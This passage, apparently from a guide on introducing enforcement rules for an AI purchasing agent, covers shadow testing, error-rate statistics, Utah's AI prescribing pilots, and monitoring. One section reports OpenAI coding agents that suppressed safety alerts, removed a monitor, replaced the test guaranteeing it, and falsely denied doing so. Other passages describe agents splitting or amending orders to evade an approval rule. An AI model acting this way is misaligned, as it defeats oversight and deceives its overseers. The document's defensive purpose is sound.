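Optimizely's observe mode also logs without stopping anything. Developers using Anthropic's agent can build a shadow stage themselves by attaching a check that logs its result and returns an empty answer, which the software treats as no objection.

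### Which rules should block from the first day

A rule should skip the shadow stage if a breach would be severe and irreversible and software can check the rule exactly. The ban on orders to unverified or sanctioned suppliers meets all three conditions. A breach can have legal consequences, and cancelling the order doesn't undo it. The check only reads two fields in the supplier's record. A month of shadow data would add little, and each breach during that month could do more harm than many delayed orders.

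The check can still go wrong if those fields are wrong. Besanson's sample contract accepts supplier records up to 24 hours old, so a supplier added to the sanctions list in the morning could still pass that afternoon. Long-standing suppliers may also count as unverified because nobody filled in the field. Before the first day, the company should test the rule on last year's orders. This would expose most gaps of this kind without putting new orders at risk.

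Rules that don't meet all three conditions need different treatment:

- If a breach would be severe and irreversible but software can't check for it exactly, a person should approve the action from the start. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is an example. If there are too many such actions to review, the agent shouldn't have the tool.
- If software can check the rule exactly but the company can cheaply undo a breach, the rule can wait. A limit on spending over 24 hours usually belongs here.
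- If a breach is minor and the check is unreliable, the rule may never need to block anything.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions in a similar way, by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. It doesn't cover how precisely software can check a rule. That precision matters more for a block than for an approval, because a person reviewing an approval request can correct a false alarm before the order is lost.

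The approval rule is harder to introduce because, although the software can compare an amount with €50,000 exactly, nobody knows yet whether the managers will answer within 600 seconds. An order that may be legitimate is denied every time they miss that deadline. It therefore makes sense to test how quickly they respond in a shadow stage. The company should keep its old approval procedure during that stage, or large orders will go out without approval.

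### A plan for the purchasing agent

A company can introduce its rules in stages by strength of enforcement, by rule, by type of action or by share of traffic. It can use different methods for different rules, as in this plan for the purchasing agent. For the first few days, the company blocks violations of the supplier rule and only observes violations of the others.

| Rule | Shadow stage | Selective enforcement | Broad enforcement |
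|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified or sanctioned supplier | Block | Block | Block |
| Order of €50,000 or more | Log the verdict and notify a manager; staff approve by the old procedure | Hold orders for machine parts | Hold all such orders |
| Total of €50,000 or more per supplier per day | Log the verdict | Hold orders for machine parts | Hold all such orders |
| Supplier known for less than 90 days | Log the verdict | Hold orders to a fixed half of these suppliers | Hold orders to all of them |
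| Spending over 24 hours | Log the verdict | Notify the finance team | Slow the agent down |

The two €50,000 rules have to start together, or the agent could avoid the first by splitting orders. The rule for new suppliers comes from Besanson's sample contract, which gives a separate team four hours to answer before the software denies the order. Almost any company can check a supplier's age exactly, but few will know how many orders the rule would hold.

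Staging by share of traffic has worked poorly in email. DMARC used to let domain owners apply a policy to a percentage of messages, such as 25 per cent. According to emailexpert, most receivers followed the setting only at 0 or 100 and handled other values unpredictably. The current standard, *RFC 9989 DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026), no longer includes the option.

The purchasing company doesn't have this problem because it runs its own checks, but it has to deal with agents that often try again after a refusal. If the software enforced a rule on a random half of all requests, a forbidden order would have an 87.5 per cent chance of getting through within three attempts. The plan therefore enforces the rule for some suppliers instead of some requests, so that the agent gets the same answer each time it retries an order.

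### What a shadow log leaves out

A shadow log records what the agent did when nothing stopped it, so it can't show how the agent would react to being blocked. Suppose the log contains a €62,000 order that the approval rule would have held. With the rule in force, the agent might wait for the manager, submit the order five more times, look for a cheaper supplier, or split the purchase, and each reaction would affect the company differently.

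Shadow data can also overstate how often a rule would intervene. In Besanson's simulation, slowing the agent down prevented about nine in ten breaches of the spending threshold, so a shadow log would have led the company to expect almost ten times as many interventions as would actually occur. SELinux's permissive mode similarly lets a program continue past an access that SELinux would otherwise have denied, and the log then records further violations that a blocked program would not have reached.

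It can understate the disruption too. A log may show that a rule would block only five orders a day, but not whether the agent could finish its work without them. In a small pilot, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found that agents still completed tasks that didn't need the blocked step, but failed those that did.

The company can fill part of this gap by testing the agent in a copy of its purchasing system. The company gives the agent the same purchasing needs as in the shadow stage, switches the blocks on and reads what the agent proposes after each refusal. The copy has no real suppliers who might accept an order by email, so the test won't reveal every way the agent could get around a rule. This is a reason to begin selective enforcement with a type of order rare enough that someone can read every run containing a refusal.

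### Trying the checks together

Checks that work well separately can fail together. Bhardwaj ran experiments with financial advice agents on Microsoft's Azure platform, which applies its own filter for harmful content to what passes through a model. Bhardwaj's software placed the contract's rules in the prompt, and terms in those rules such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints" set off the filter, which blocked 40 to 60 per cent of legitimate sessions.

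To continue the experiment, Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording of the contract. This was reasonable for an experiment on contracts, but the main results don't show how the contract performs alongside the stricter filter, and a company may not be free to loosen its filter.

The incident also shows that a shadow stage isn't always harmless. If the purchasing agent's contract were in shadow but its text were already in the prompt, the platform's filter could stop half of the sessions while the contract blocked nothing. The contract's log might still show few breaches, because Bhardwaj's software recorded a filtered reply as an empty response, and an agent that does nothing rarely breaks a rule. The company should therefore count completed orders as well as breaches, and compare them with the days before the contract's text went into the prompt.

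Log-only modes don't necessarily test rules in combination. AWS compares each log-only rule with the active rules, but not with the other log-only rules. If two log-only rules would each block the same order, that order appears in both counts, so adding the counts overstates how many orders would be blocked. The company can get a combined verdict by activating all the rules and putting the whole policy engine into log-only mode. But the engine then blocks nothing, including orders to sanctioned suppliers, so the purchasing system itself has to enforce the supplier rule during the test.

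A full rehearsal includes everything that can stop or change an action: the platform's filter, the contract, the agent's credentials, the purchasing system's own limits and the software that notifies managers. It should use ordinary orders, because checks that block everything would score well on a test made up only of attacks.

### Stepping back a stage

Some rules will cause trouble after they start blocking, so the company should decide beforehand how to withdraw them. It should withdraw one rule at a time. On AWS's service, an operator can return a single rule to log-only mode without changing its name, identifier or definition. Switching the whole engine to log-only mode would also fix the problem, but it would stop every other rule in that engine from blocking.

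The purchasing company can also relax a rule without switching it off. PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489* describes a testing mode in the new DMARC standard that lowers enforcement by one step, so receivers treat "reject" as "quarantine" and "quarantine" as "none". Similarly, if a purchasing rule blocks too many legitimate orders, the software can hold them for a manager instead. If it holds too many, the software can let them through and notify the manager. For the approval rule, letting orders through is safe only if staff can return to the old approval procedure, so the company shouldn't abolish that procedure on the day enforcement begins.

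The company shouldn't move the supplier rule back to an earlier stage of enforcement. Suppose a fault in the supplier register makes every supplier look unverified, so the agent can't order anything. If the company relaxed the rule, the agent could buy from sanctioned suppliers until the fault was fixed. It would be safer to pause the agent's ordering and have staff check suppliers by hand before placing urgent orders.

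When the approval rule returns to an earlier stage, a manager should still decide on each order already on hold. If the software released them all, any order the manager was going to refuse would go through. The agent shouldn't resubmit held orders while they await a decision, or the company may buy the same parts twice.

Only an operator should be able to change a rule's mode, and the agent's credentials must not allow it. The log should record who made the change, why, and when it expires. Without an expiry date, a temporary step back can become permanent, as with the email domains that never left "none". On that date, the rule returns to enforcement if it again meets the standard for promotion. A rule that the company has rewritten goes through the shadow stage first. AWS can take a few seconds to apply a change of mode, so the operator should confirm with a test order that the new mode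 is in effect before the agent resumes work.

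## Deciding when a rule is ready to block actions

A company should write down the standard for promoting a rule before the shadow stage begins, because a standard chosen afterwards tends to fit whatever the log shows. The standard needs limits on false allows, false blocks and false reviews, a minimum number of judged cases for each type of action, and a plan for reversing the promotion. The limits are easy to get wrong, because a check that correctly allows 98 per cent of legitimate orders can still be wrong in most of its blocks if few orders break the rule.

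### Which cases to count

To calculate any error rate, somebody has to supply the correct verdicts to compare with the software's. In the shadow stage, reviewers can judge logged orders without seeing what the software decided. For their 150 regulatory cases, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues froze the software's predictions first, then had two judges work without seeing those predictions or each other's answers.

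They then calculated two rates:

- False-allow rate = actions allowed that should have been denied or reviewed ÷ all actions
- False-review rate = permitted actions sent to review ÷ all actions

They give no formula for false blocks, but the matching one would be the number of permitted actions the software denied, divided by the total number of actions.

Dividing a check's errors by all actions hides its failures on rare breaches. Suppose 5 of 1,000 orders break a rule and the check lets all five through. Its false-allow rate is only 0.5 per cent, although it caught no breaches. When deciding whether a rule is ready to block actions, it is better to divide by only the actions where the error was possible, in this case the five orders that broke the rule.

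| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| False-allow rate | False allows ÷ actions that should be denied or reviewed |
| False-block rate | False blocks ÷ permitted actions |
| False-review rate | False reviews ÷ permitted actions |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | False blocks ÷ all blocks |

The difference can be large. VeriWeave Govern needlessly held up 30 actions for review, which was 20 per cent of the 150 regulatory cases but 37.5 per cent of the 80 that the judges considered permissible without review. The rates below use the table's formulas unless otherwise stated.

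### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a day, 5 of them based on forged quotes. A classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of those 5 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 995. If every flagged order is blocked, an average day has 4.75 bad orders blocked and 19.9 good ones, so about 81 per cent of the blocks are wrong.

If a share b of actions are breaches, and the check detects a share d of them and has a false-block rate of f (the share of non-breaching actions it blocks), then the share of blocks that are wrong is f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + db]. Improving detection barely helps here, because 80 per cent of the blocks would be wrong even with perfect detection. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.2 per cent reduces the share of wrong blocks to about 30 per cent.

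The share of blocks that are wrong also depends on how common breaches are. If the same classifier were used to detect something as frequent as the large orders in Besanson's simulation, which make up 26.8 of every 1,000, only about 43 per cent of its blocks would be wrong. A company therefore can't work out how many of its own blocks will be justified from a vendor's figures for detection and false alarms alone.

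A rule can still merit promotion even if a high share of its blocks are wrong. Besanson suggests choosing the point at which a check fires by minimising the expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of a false block, a false allow and an escalation, each multiplied by its probability. In the sample specification, admitting an invalid order costs 50 times as much as blocking a valid one. At that ratio, the classifier's daily blocks prevent 237.5 units of harm and cause 19.9. The blocks would be worthwhile as long as a forged quote cost more than about 4.2 times as much as a false block.

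The 50 is only a sample value, though, and the calculation leaves out how people react. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many unnecessary reviews lead teams to bypass the check or approve without thinking. For the forged quotes, the company could have someone review the 25 flagged orders each day and start blocking only when a version of the rule raises fewer false alarms.

### How many cases are enough

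If a check's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, after a run with no mistakes, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper bound is therefore about 3 per cent after 100 cases without a mistake, 0.6 per cent after 500, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

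Here n counts only cases in which the error could have occurred. Nearly all of the purchasing agent's orders are legitimate, so the company can collect 3,000 orders that could be falsely blocked in about three days. To lower the bound on false allows to 1 per cent, the company needs 300 actual breaches, which take 60 working days to collect at 5 forged quotes a day. For the approval rule, collecting them takes only about 11 working days, because the agent places about 27 large orders a day.

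The company can't tell from the software's log which breaches the check missed, because a missed breach looks like any other allowed order. Reading allowed orders at random is impractical when breaches are rare. If the check detects 95 per cent of breaches, only about one in 3,900 allowed orders would rest on a forged quote. The company needs another source of evidence, such as invoices that the finance team later disputes, or test orders with forged quotes that it plants in a copy of the purchasing system. Planted orders are quick to produce but only cover the forgeries that somebody thought of.

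Independent cases are also hard to get. The company may learn little more from three hundred orders to one supplier, all made from the same template, than it did from the first.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah under an agreement that sets out when human review may decrease. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages. Until the pilot reaches 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The AI then prescribes for another 400 patients without prior review, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions monthly.

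According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), each advance requires the reviewing physicians to agree with at least 95 per cent of the AI's prescriptions, in addition to the patient count. The AI must also not have missed a single "hard stop", a case it has to refer to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug, such as a minor or a pregnant patient.

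If none of the first 100 patients receives a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. After 500 such patients, the upper bound falls to 0.6 per cent, provided that the reviews would have caught any harm. The hard-stop condition is weaker than it sounds, because only patients who should have triggered a hard stop count towards it. If there were 10 of them among the first 100 and none were missed, the true miss rate could still be about 26 per cent. The 3/n shortcut slightly overstates the bound for samples this small. If 95 out of 100 decisions agree, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10 per cent.

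The final stage can easily miss rare errors. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 are harmful, a random 10 per cent sample will include none of the 5 about 59 per cent of the time. Physicians also review every reported adverse event, and the stakes are low because the pilot covers eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same evidence would be weak for a drug that can cause serious harm.

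Utah tightened its coverage requirement in an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medications now needs 250 of its own. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a record with no errors would have left an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the error rate for each group. With 250 per group, the bound is 1.2 per cent. A purchasing company has the same problem if most of its shadow data comes from office supplies and it wants to block orders for machine parts.

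Doctronic's early results also show that the rate of agreement between physicians and an AI depends on which cases are counted. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who found 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious.

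Out of 1,000 cases, that makes about 65 in which the AI recommended renewal but the physician wanted more information, and 193 in which the physician agreed with the AI that a referral was needed. The AI therefore recommended renewal in about 25 per cent of the cases that, in the physicians' view, needed more than a renewal. This is its false-allow rate as the table defines it, and it is higher than the 91 per cent agreement suggests.

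These were recommendations, and a physician reviewed all of them before any renewal. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also states that the reported disagreements carried at most minor to moderate risk. Some of these disagreements may reflect differences between doctors, since the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. A company can measure how often its reviewers disagree by giving some of the same orders to two of them. If they disagree on 5 per cent of orders, it makes little sense to require the software to agree with either of them 99 per cent of the time.

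### Deciding as the results come in

The 3/n bound assumes that the company fixes n in advance. A team breaks this assumption if it checks the log every morning and promotes the rule after the first long enough run without an error. A check that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate orders has only a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on a given set of 149, but a team that keeps waiting for such a run will eventually get one.

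Sequential testing lets the company decide after any case without this flaw. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The company first chooses a false-block rate that it would be happy with, say 0.2 per cent, and one that it would not accept, say 2 per cent. It also chooses how often it may make the wrong decision, here 5 per cent in either direction.

It then keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each legitimate order adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result is under the bad rate than under the good one:

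- If the software lets the order through, the score changes by ln(0.98/0.998), or about −0.018.
- If the software wrongly blocks it, the score changes by ln(0.02/0.002), or about +2.303.

When the score falls to −2.944, which is −ln(0.95/0.05), the check passes. When it rises to +2.944, the check fails. Otherwise the test continues.

A check passes after 162 legitimate orders if it blocks none of them. Each false block adds about 127 error-free orders to that requirement, and the check fails if it makes two false blocks within the first 93 orders. If the check's true false-block rate is 0.2 per cent, this test needs about 200 orders on average. A fixed sample with the same limits on wrong decisions would need about 313 and could tolerate two false blocks.

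The purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a day, so needing about 100 fewer for the test helps little unless a person has to judge each one. The method is more useful for breaches, which are rare, and for cases that take a lot of work to review, such as those in Utah, where two physicians review each early prescription. It still needs independent cases, and the company should run a separate test for each type of action. The company should also keep a minimum duration for each test, since 162 orders from one Tuesday morning contain no month-end purchases.

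### Benchmarks built from the system's own rules

Teams may be tempted to use synthetic cases to avoid the wait. VeriWeave Govern was tested on 60,000 of them, in 30 runs of 2,000, covering areas such as healthcare, financial services and public administration. It made no false allows and gave the right verdict in 98.9 per cent of cases.

Applying the 3/n formula to all 60,000 cases would give an upper bound of 0.005 per cent. That would be far too optimistic, because one generator produced all the cases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues calculate their margins of error from the 30 runs instead of treating the 60,000 cases as independent.

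A larger problem is that the answer key comes from a program that follows the same principles about evidence and review as the software under test, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the purchasing company generated 60,000 orders and marked each one "review" if the amount was at least €50,000. Its software makes the same comparison, so it would score almost perfectly. The test could expose a programming error, but not the agent's habit of splitting large orders, because the answer key would also mark each part "allow".

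Such a benchmark also makes competing systems look bad. A conventional system that grants permissions by role gave the right verdict in only 59 per cent of cases. Many of the cases depend on missing documents or required reviews, which that system could not represent.

The synthetic cases are more useful for showing what each part of the software contributes. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, they also measured how often the software let through manipulated requests that it should have stopped or reviewed.

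| Part removed | False allows, share of all cases | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Check on evidence | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Precedence for denials | 21.2% | 0% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the rule version in force at the time | 6.7% | 0% |
| Check for contradictory documents | 0.1% | 0.7% |

When denials did not take precedence, the software wrongly allowed a fifth of all cases, yet none of the attacks succeeded. The attacks included forged signatures, outdated documents and floods of irrelevant evidence, and evidently none depended on conflicting rules. A company that tested only against attacks would have concluded that giving denials precedence made no difference.

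The 150 regulatory cases are a better test because human judges supplied the answers, marking 80 cases as permissible, 20 as needing review and 50 as prohibited. Neither VeriWeave Govern nor Gemma 4 31B, a language model given the same scenarios, made any false allows. VeriWeave Govern made 30 errors, all of them needless reviews. Gemma made only four, sending one permissible case and three prohibited cases to review.

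But only 70 of the 150 cases gave either system a chance to make one, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 4 per cent for both. If the purchasing agent's check missed 4 per cent of large orders, about one a day would go out without approval. The two judges agreed on all 150 cases and were nearly always confident, which suggests that the constructed scenarios were clearer than real orders would be.

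### When enforcement fails

A company also has to allow for failures after the check reaches the right verdict. The agent may find another route to the tool, someone may configure the rule wrongly, or the monitor may be down. In the procurement simulation, Besanson varied these failures separately from missed detections, with 50 runs of 1,000 orders for each combination.

With 10 per cent missed detections and 5 per cent enforcement failures, 3.66 large orders per 1,000 got through, compared with 26.8 under a later audit. Missed detections alone accounted for 2.52 and enforcement failures alone for 1.20, which together roughly equal the combined figure. When both rates were 1 per cent, 0.46 large orders per 1,000 got through.

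For the purchasing agent, 3.66 a day means about 18 unapproved large orders a week, which is a clear reason not to rely on the rule alone. Even 0.46 a day means one every two days. If the check's errors are random and the agent tries three times, the chance of at least one miss rises from 10 per cent to 27 per cent.

Besanson concludes that the remaining breaches depend on errors in enforcement rather than on how often the agent has a chance to break the rule. The sweep can't show this, because the mix of orders stayed the same. If a check misses 10 per cent of large orders, twice as many large orders should lead to about twice as many breaches. A company whose purchases are growing should therefore set a limit on weekly breaches as well as on the error rate.

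### Promoting the approval rule for machine parts

Suppose the purchasing company wants to start holding orders for machine parts of €50,000 or more. Before the shadow stage, it set three conditions: an upper bound of 3 per cent on the rate of false allows, no more than two wrongly denied orders a week, and separate figures for each type of purchase. Besanson's sample specification permits no false allows for this rule, but no sample can establish that the rate is zero. The company can test the comparison with €50,000 directly by submitting orders just below, at and above the threshold. It needs the real orders to find wrong data and other routes.

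In the first week, the finance team compares the log with supplier invoices and finds four large orders that the check missed. The agent created each one below €50,000 and then raised the amount with a tool for amending orders, which the rule doesn't cover. The company takes that tool away from the agent and has staff make amendments. It then restarts the count because the system has changed.

Over the next 20 working days, the agent places 540 large orders, and the check flags all of them. Of these, 120 are for machine parts, so the upper bound for that type is about 2.5 per cent. Only 20 are for computer equipment, so the bound is about 14 per cent and the rule stays in shadow mode for those orders.

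Over the four weeks, the managers fail to answer in time for 2 of the 120 orders. Staff approve both under the old procedure, but the software would have denied them with enforcement on. That is an average of one denial every two weeks, and even the upper bound of about 5 per cent would mean fewer than two a week. The rule meets its conditions for machine parts. The limit on daily totals per supplier has to pass its own test before the two rules start together.

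The head of purchasing, who owns the rule, signs the decision together with the head of finance, who isn't under pressure to get orders out quickly. Utah has a similar arrangement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession have to approve them. The signed document lists the version of the contract, the type of purchase, the case counts, the limits and the decision's expiry date.

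It also lists what would reverse the decision. If a large order for machine parts goes out without approval, staff go back to approving every large order by the old procedure, while the software keeps holding the ones it catches. Similarly, in Utah's pilots for new treatments, a critical system failure or a severe adverse event returns the AI to full physician review. If the software wrongly denies more than two orders in a week, it passes unanswered orders to staff instead of denying them. A new model or a new version of the purchasing system cancels the promotion until the company repeats the tests. Either signatory alone can withdraw the rule, but both must sign before it blocks orders again.

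## Monitoring the agent and the checks continuously

The company promoted the approval rule to its next stage based on four weeks of shadow data. The agent's behaviour can change after that, and the software that checks it can crash, slow down or miss orders that take another route. The company has to monitor the agent and the checks separately, because a day without recorded breaches could mean either that the agent kept the rules or that the check was off.

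### A record of every action

Besanson requires the log to show where the software evaluated each rule and what it did in response, in addition to the request, the state, the check results and who was responsible. The company should also record which version of the contract was in force. For the €62,000 order of machine parts, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| State before the action | Supplier verified, sanctions list three hours old, no earlier orders from this supplier today |
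| Proposal | Create a purchase order for €62,000 |
| Contract version | 14 |
| Checks run | Supplier rule, large orders, daily total per supplier, spending over 24 hours |
| Verdict | Review, because of the amount and the daily total |
| Response | Order on hold from 10:14, released at 10:19 |
| Responsible person | The purchasing manager who approved it |
| Result | Order number from the purchasing system |

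The version number matters because the company may later change the threshold, and an auditor has to judge each order by the rules in force on the day of the order.

A missing record should count as a failure, because nobody can tell from it whether the supplier check found nothing wrong or never ran. Suppose the check is down for an hour, so 125 of the day's 1,000 orders go out without a verdict, and the rest pass. If the company counts only recorded verdicts, it will see no failures, whereas counting the missing ones gives a failure rate of 12.5 per cent, and somebody will investigate.

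Besanson's requirement covers only the actions in the log, so a log can meet it even if it omits some orders. To find the missing orders, the company has to compare the log with records that the agent and its checks don't produce. Every order number in the purchasing system should match one entry in the log, and every supplier invoice should match an order number. An order that the agent placed by email will appear only among the invoices, perhaps weeks later.

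The software should log the proposal and the verdict before it releases an order, and add the result afterwards. If it can't write to the log, it should hold the order. When a record has a verdict but no result, someone has to look up the order in the purchasing system before the agent tries again.

### Monitoring the checks

The company should measure a check's availability as the share of orders that received a verdict from every applicable rule. The more common measure, the share of time that a server is running, can stay high even when the check no longer receives any orders.

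The agent places about 27 large orders a day, so if they arrive independently, the chance of a two-hour stretch without one is about 1 in 800. As a rough test, two hours without the approval rule firing is reason to investigate whether the check has stopped working or the agent has started to split its orders.

A slow check can time out, and it may then fail open and let the action through unchecked. The purchasing contract allows the approval rule 5 milliseconds. Bhardwaj measured less than 10 milliseconds per action for a contract with 12 rules and less than 25 for one with 100, which is very little compared with the seconds a model needs to reply. But a check that queries a remote sanctions database can take far longer. The company should therefore track the slowest checks and the number of timeouts, because an average would hide both.

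The company tests the whole arrangement by planting violations. A small program submits a €50,000 order to a test supplier that the company controls, and the software should hold it. With a test every half hour, the company discovers a silent failure after 15 minutes on average. By then the agent has placed about 31 orders, including, on average, less than one large order. With one test a day, discovery takes half a working day on average, by which time the agent has placed 500 orders, 13 of them large.

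The tests should cover every route the agent could take, including the email account, the command line and any tool for amending orders. A test that used only the main purchasing tool would have missed the amendments that got around the approval rule in the shadow stage. The company should keep the test orders out of its statistics, because reliably catching 16 planted orders a day would make a check look better than it is.

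A working check is of little use if nobody responds to its alerts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. The purchasing company should count a planted violation as caught only when a named person has acknowledged the alert.

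### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which the company's coding agents weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post anything in the company's chat while searching it. The agent first concluded that the instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed itself and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

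In the second case, the agent removed the monitor while adapting a program to match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable monitoring, but it passed a looser version of this instruction to a helper agent, and both then treated the looser wording as permission. A test requiring the monitor's absence also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

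The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. Neither agent was carrying out an attack. OpenAI doesn't yet know why they interpreted the instructions this way, and is testing whether the models fail to understand the purpose of monitoring or tend to evade it.

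A company can act without knowing the answer, because an agent that lacks permission to change its monitor can't do so for either reason. The agent must therefore have no write access to:

- the code and settings of the checks, including their thresholds
- the list of people who receive alerts
- the tests that confirm the checks are running
- the log, except through software that can only add entries
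- the data that define normal behaviour.

The same restriction has to apply to anything the agent starts. OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched new software with monitoring switched off.

These limits are easy to impose on the purchasing agent, which has no reason to edit software. A coding agent that the company's developers use to maintain the purchasing system may be the greater danger, because it has good reason to edit the code around the check and could remove the check while tidying up. The company should keep the monitor in a separate repository, or at least require a person to approve every change to the monitor's files with credentials that no agent holds.

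OpenAI's first remedy was to give the automatic reviewer of its coding agents specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. This is weaker than withholding the permission an agent would need, because the reviewer can only block attempts it recognises. OpenAI already required this reviewer for all internal use of its coding agents and expected it to stop them from getting around security measures, yet both changes went through. OpenAI also plans to shut down any workload that can't meet its monitoring requirements, which wouldn't depend on recognising what the agent did.

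The false denial is a reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own work. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's earlier tests also sometimes tried to conceal their behaviour. A program that the agent cannot access can compare the monitor's current settings with the approved ones every few minutes and alert an operator if they differ.

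### A score for drift

With working checks and a complete log, the company can turn to the agent. An agent may keep every hard constraint and still change gradually, for example by consulting fewer suppliers or sending more emails. Bhardwaj's drift score is meant to capture such changes in a single number between 0 and 1:

D = w₁ × (1 − C) + w₂ × JSD(P, Q)

C is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is keeping, so 1 − C is the compliance gap. P contains the share of each type of action in a recent window, and Q contains the same shares from a reference period in which the agent behaved well. The user chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, but Bhardwaj recommends giving compliance the larger one.

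JSD stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares each of them with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no type of action in common.

Suppose that in the reference period 60 per cent of the purchasing agent's actions were supplier lookups, 30 per cent were orders and 10 per cent were emails. This week the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The averages of the two periods are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.052. If the agent is also breaking one of ten equally weighted constraints, and the drift score gives violations a weight of 0.7 and divergence a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.052, or about 0.086.

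The compliance gap grows only after the agent has broken a constraint. The divergence can in principle grow earlier, and Bhardwaj presents it as the early warning. But in this example, tripling the share of emails added only 0.016 to the score.

A serious change can have an even smaller effect on the divergence. If the company sorted orders by size and the agent began splitting every large one, the share of large orders would fall from 2.7 per cent to zero. The divergence would be only about 0.014, even though the agent had completely evaded the approval rule. Counting large orders would reveal this within hours.

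Chance also produces divergence. If there are 30 equally common types of action and the window covers 100 actions, the score will show a divergence of about 0.05 on average even if the agent hasn't changed at all. With a window of 1,000 actions, this falls to about 0.005. (The reference period also goes out of date as the company's purchasing changes.)

### The model behind the score

Bhardwaj describes how drift develops over time with an equation:

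dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The first term, α, is the rate at which the agent drifts away from the contract. The second, γD, is enforcement's pull, which gets stronger as drift increases. The last term adds random fluctuations of size σ, since W is a random walk in continuous time. On average, drift stops changing when α − γD = 0, so it settles at a mean of α/γ.

With α = 0.02 and a recovery strength of γ = 0.2 per step, the mean score is 0.1. At first, an agent with a score of 0.3 moves back by an average of 0.04 per step, because 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.04, and an agent at 0.05 drifts up by 0.01. If σ = 0.02, the standard deviation around the mean is σ/√(2γ), or about 0.03, and the score is above 0.2 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 steps. If the company doubles γ to 0.4, the mean falls to 0.05.

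The paper's main condition is that drift stays bounded if γ is greater than α. This only guarantees a mean drift score below 1, and the score can't exceed 1 anyway. To keep the mean at 0.1, γ must be ten times α.

The pull towards α/γ is built into the equation, so the mathematics can't establish that real agents behave this way. Showing that they do would require data in which the score settles and stronger recovery lowers it.

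### Testing the model on 1,980 sessions

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in which language models gave financial advice. Of these, 420 compared seven models with and without a contract over six turns of conversation, 240 extended the comparison to twelve turns, 720 added adversarial prompts, and 600 removed parts of the contract. Another language model judged each reply against 12 constraints.

In the first comparison, sessions with a contract averaged 6.15 soft violations, against 0.10 in the replayed sessions without one. If the contract only revealed violations that were already happening, the two averages should be similar.

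The figures for individual models suggest something else happened. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations over six turns, and the published effect size implies that nearly every session had exactly six. This looks more like a single constraint failing at every turn than advice going wrong in different ways. Either missing values in the replay or the rules in the prompt could produce this pattern. Bhardwaj changed the prompt and the monitoring together, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Running the live monitor on agents that haven't been given the rules would separate them.

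Hard compliance barely differed, at 97.3 per cent with a contract and 96.1 per cent without. The software logged hard violations but did not try to correct them, so this comparison does not test blocking.

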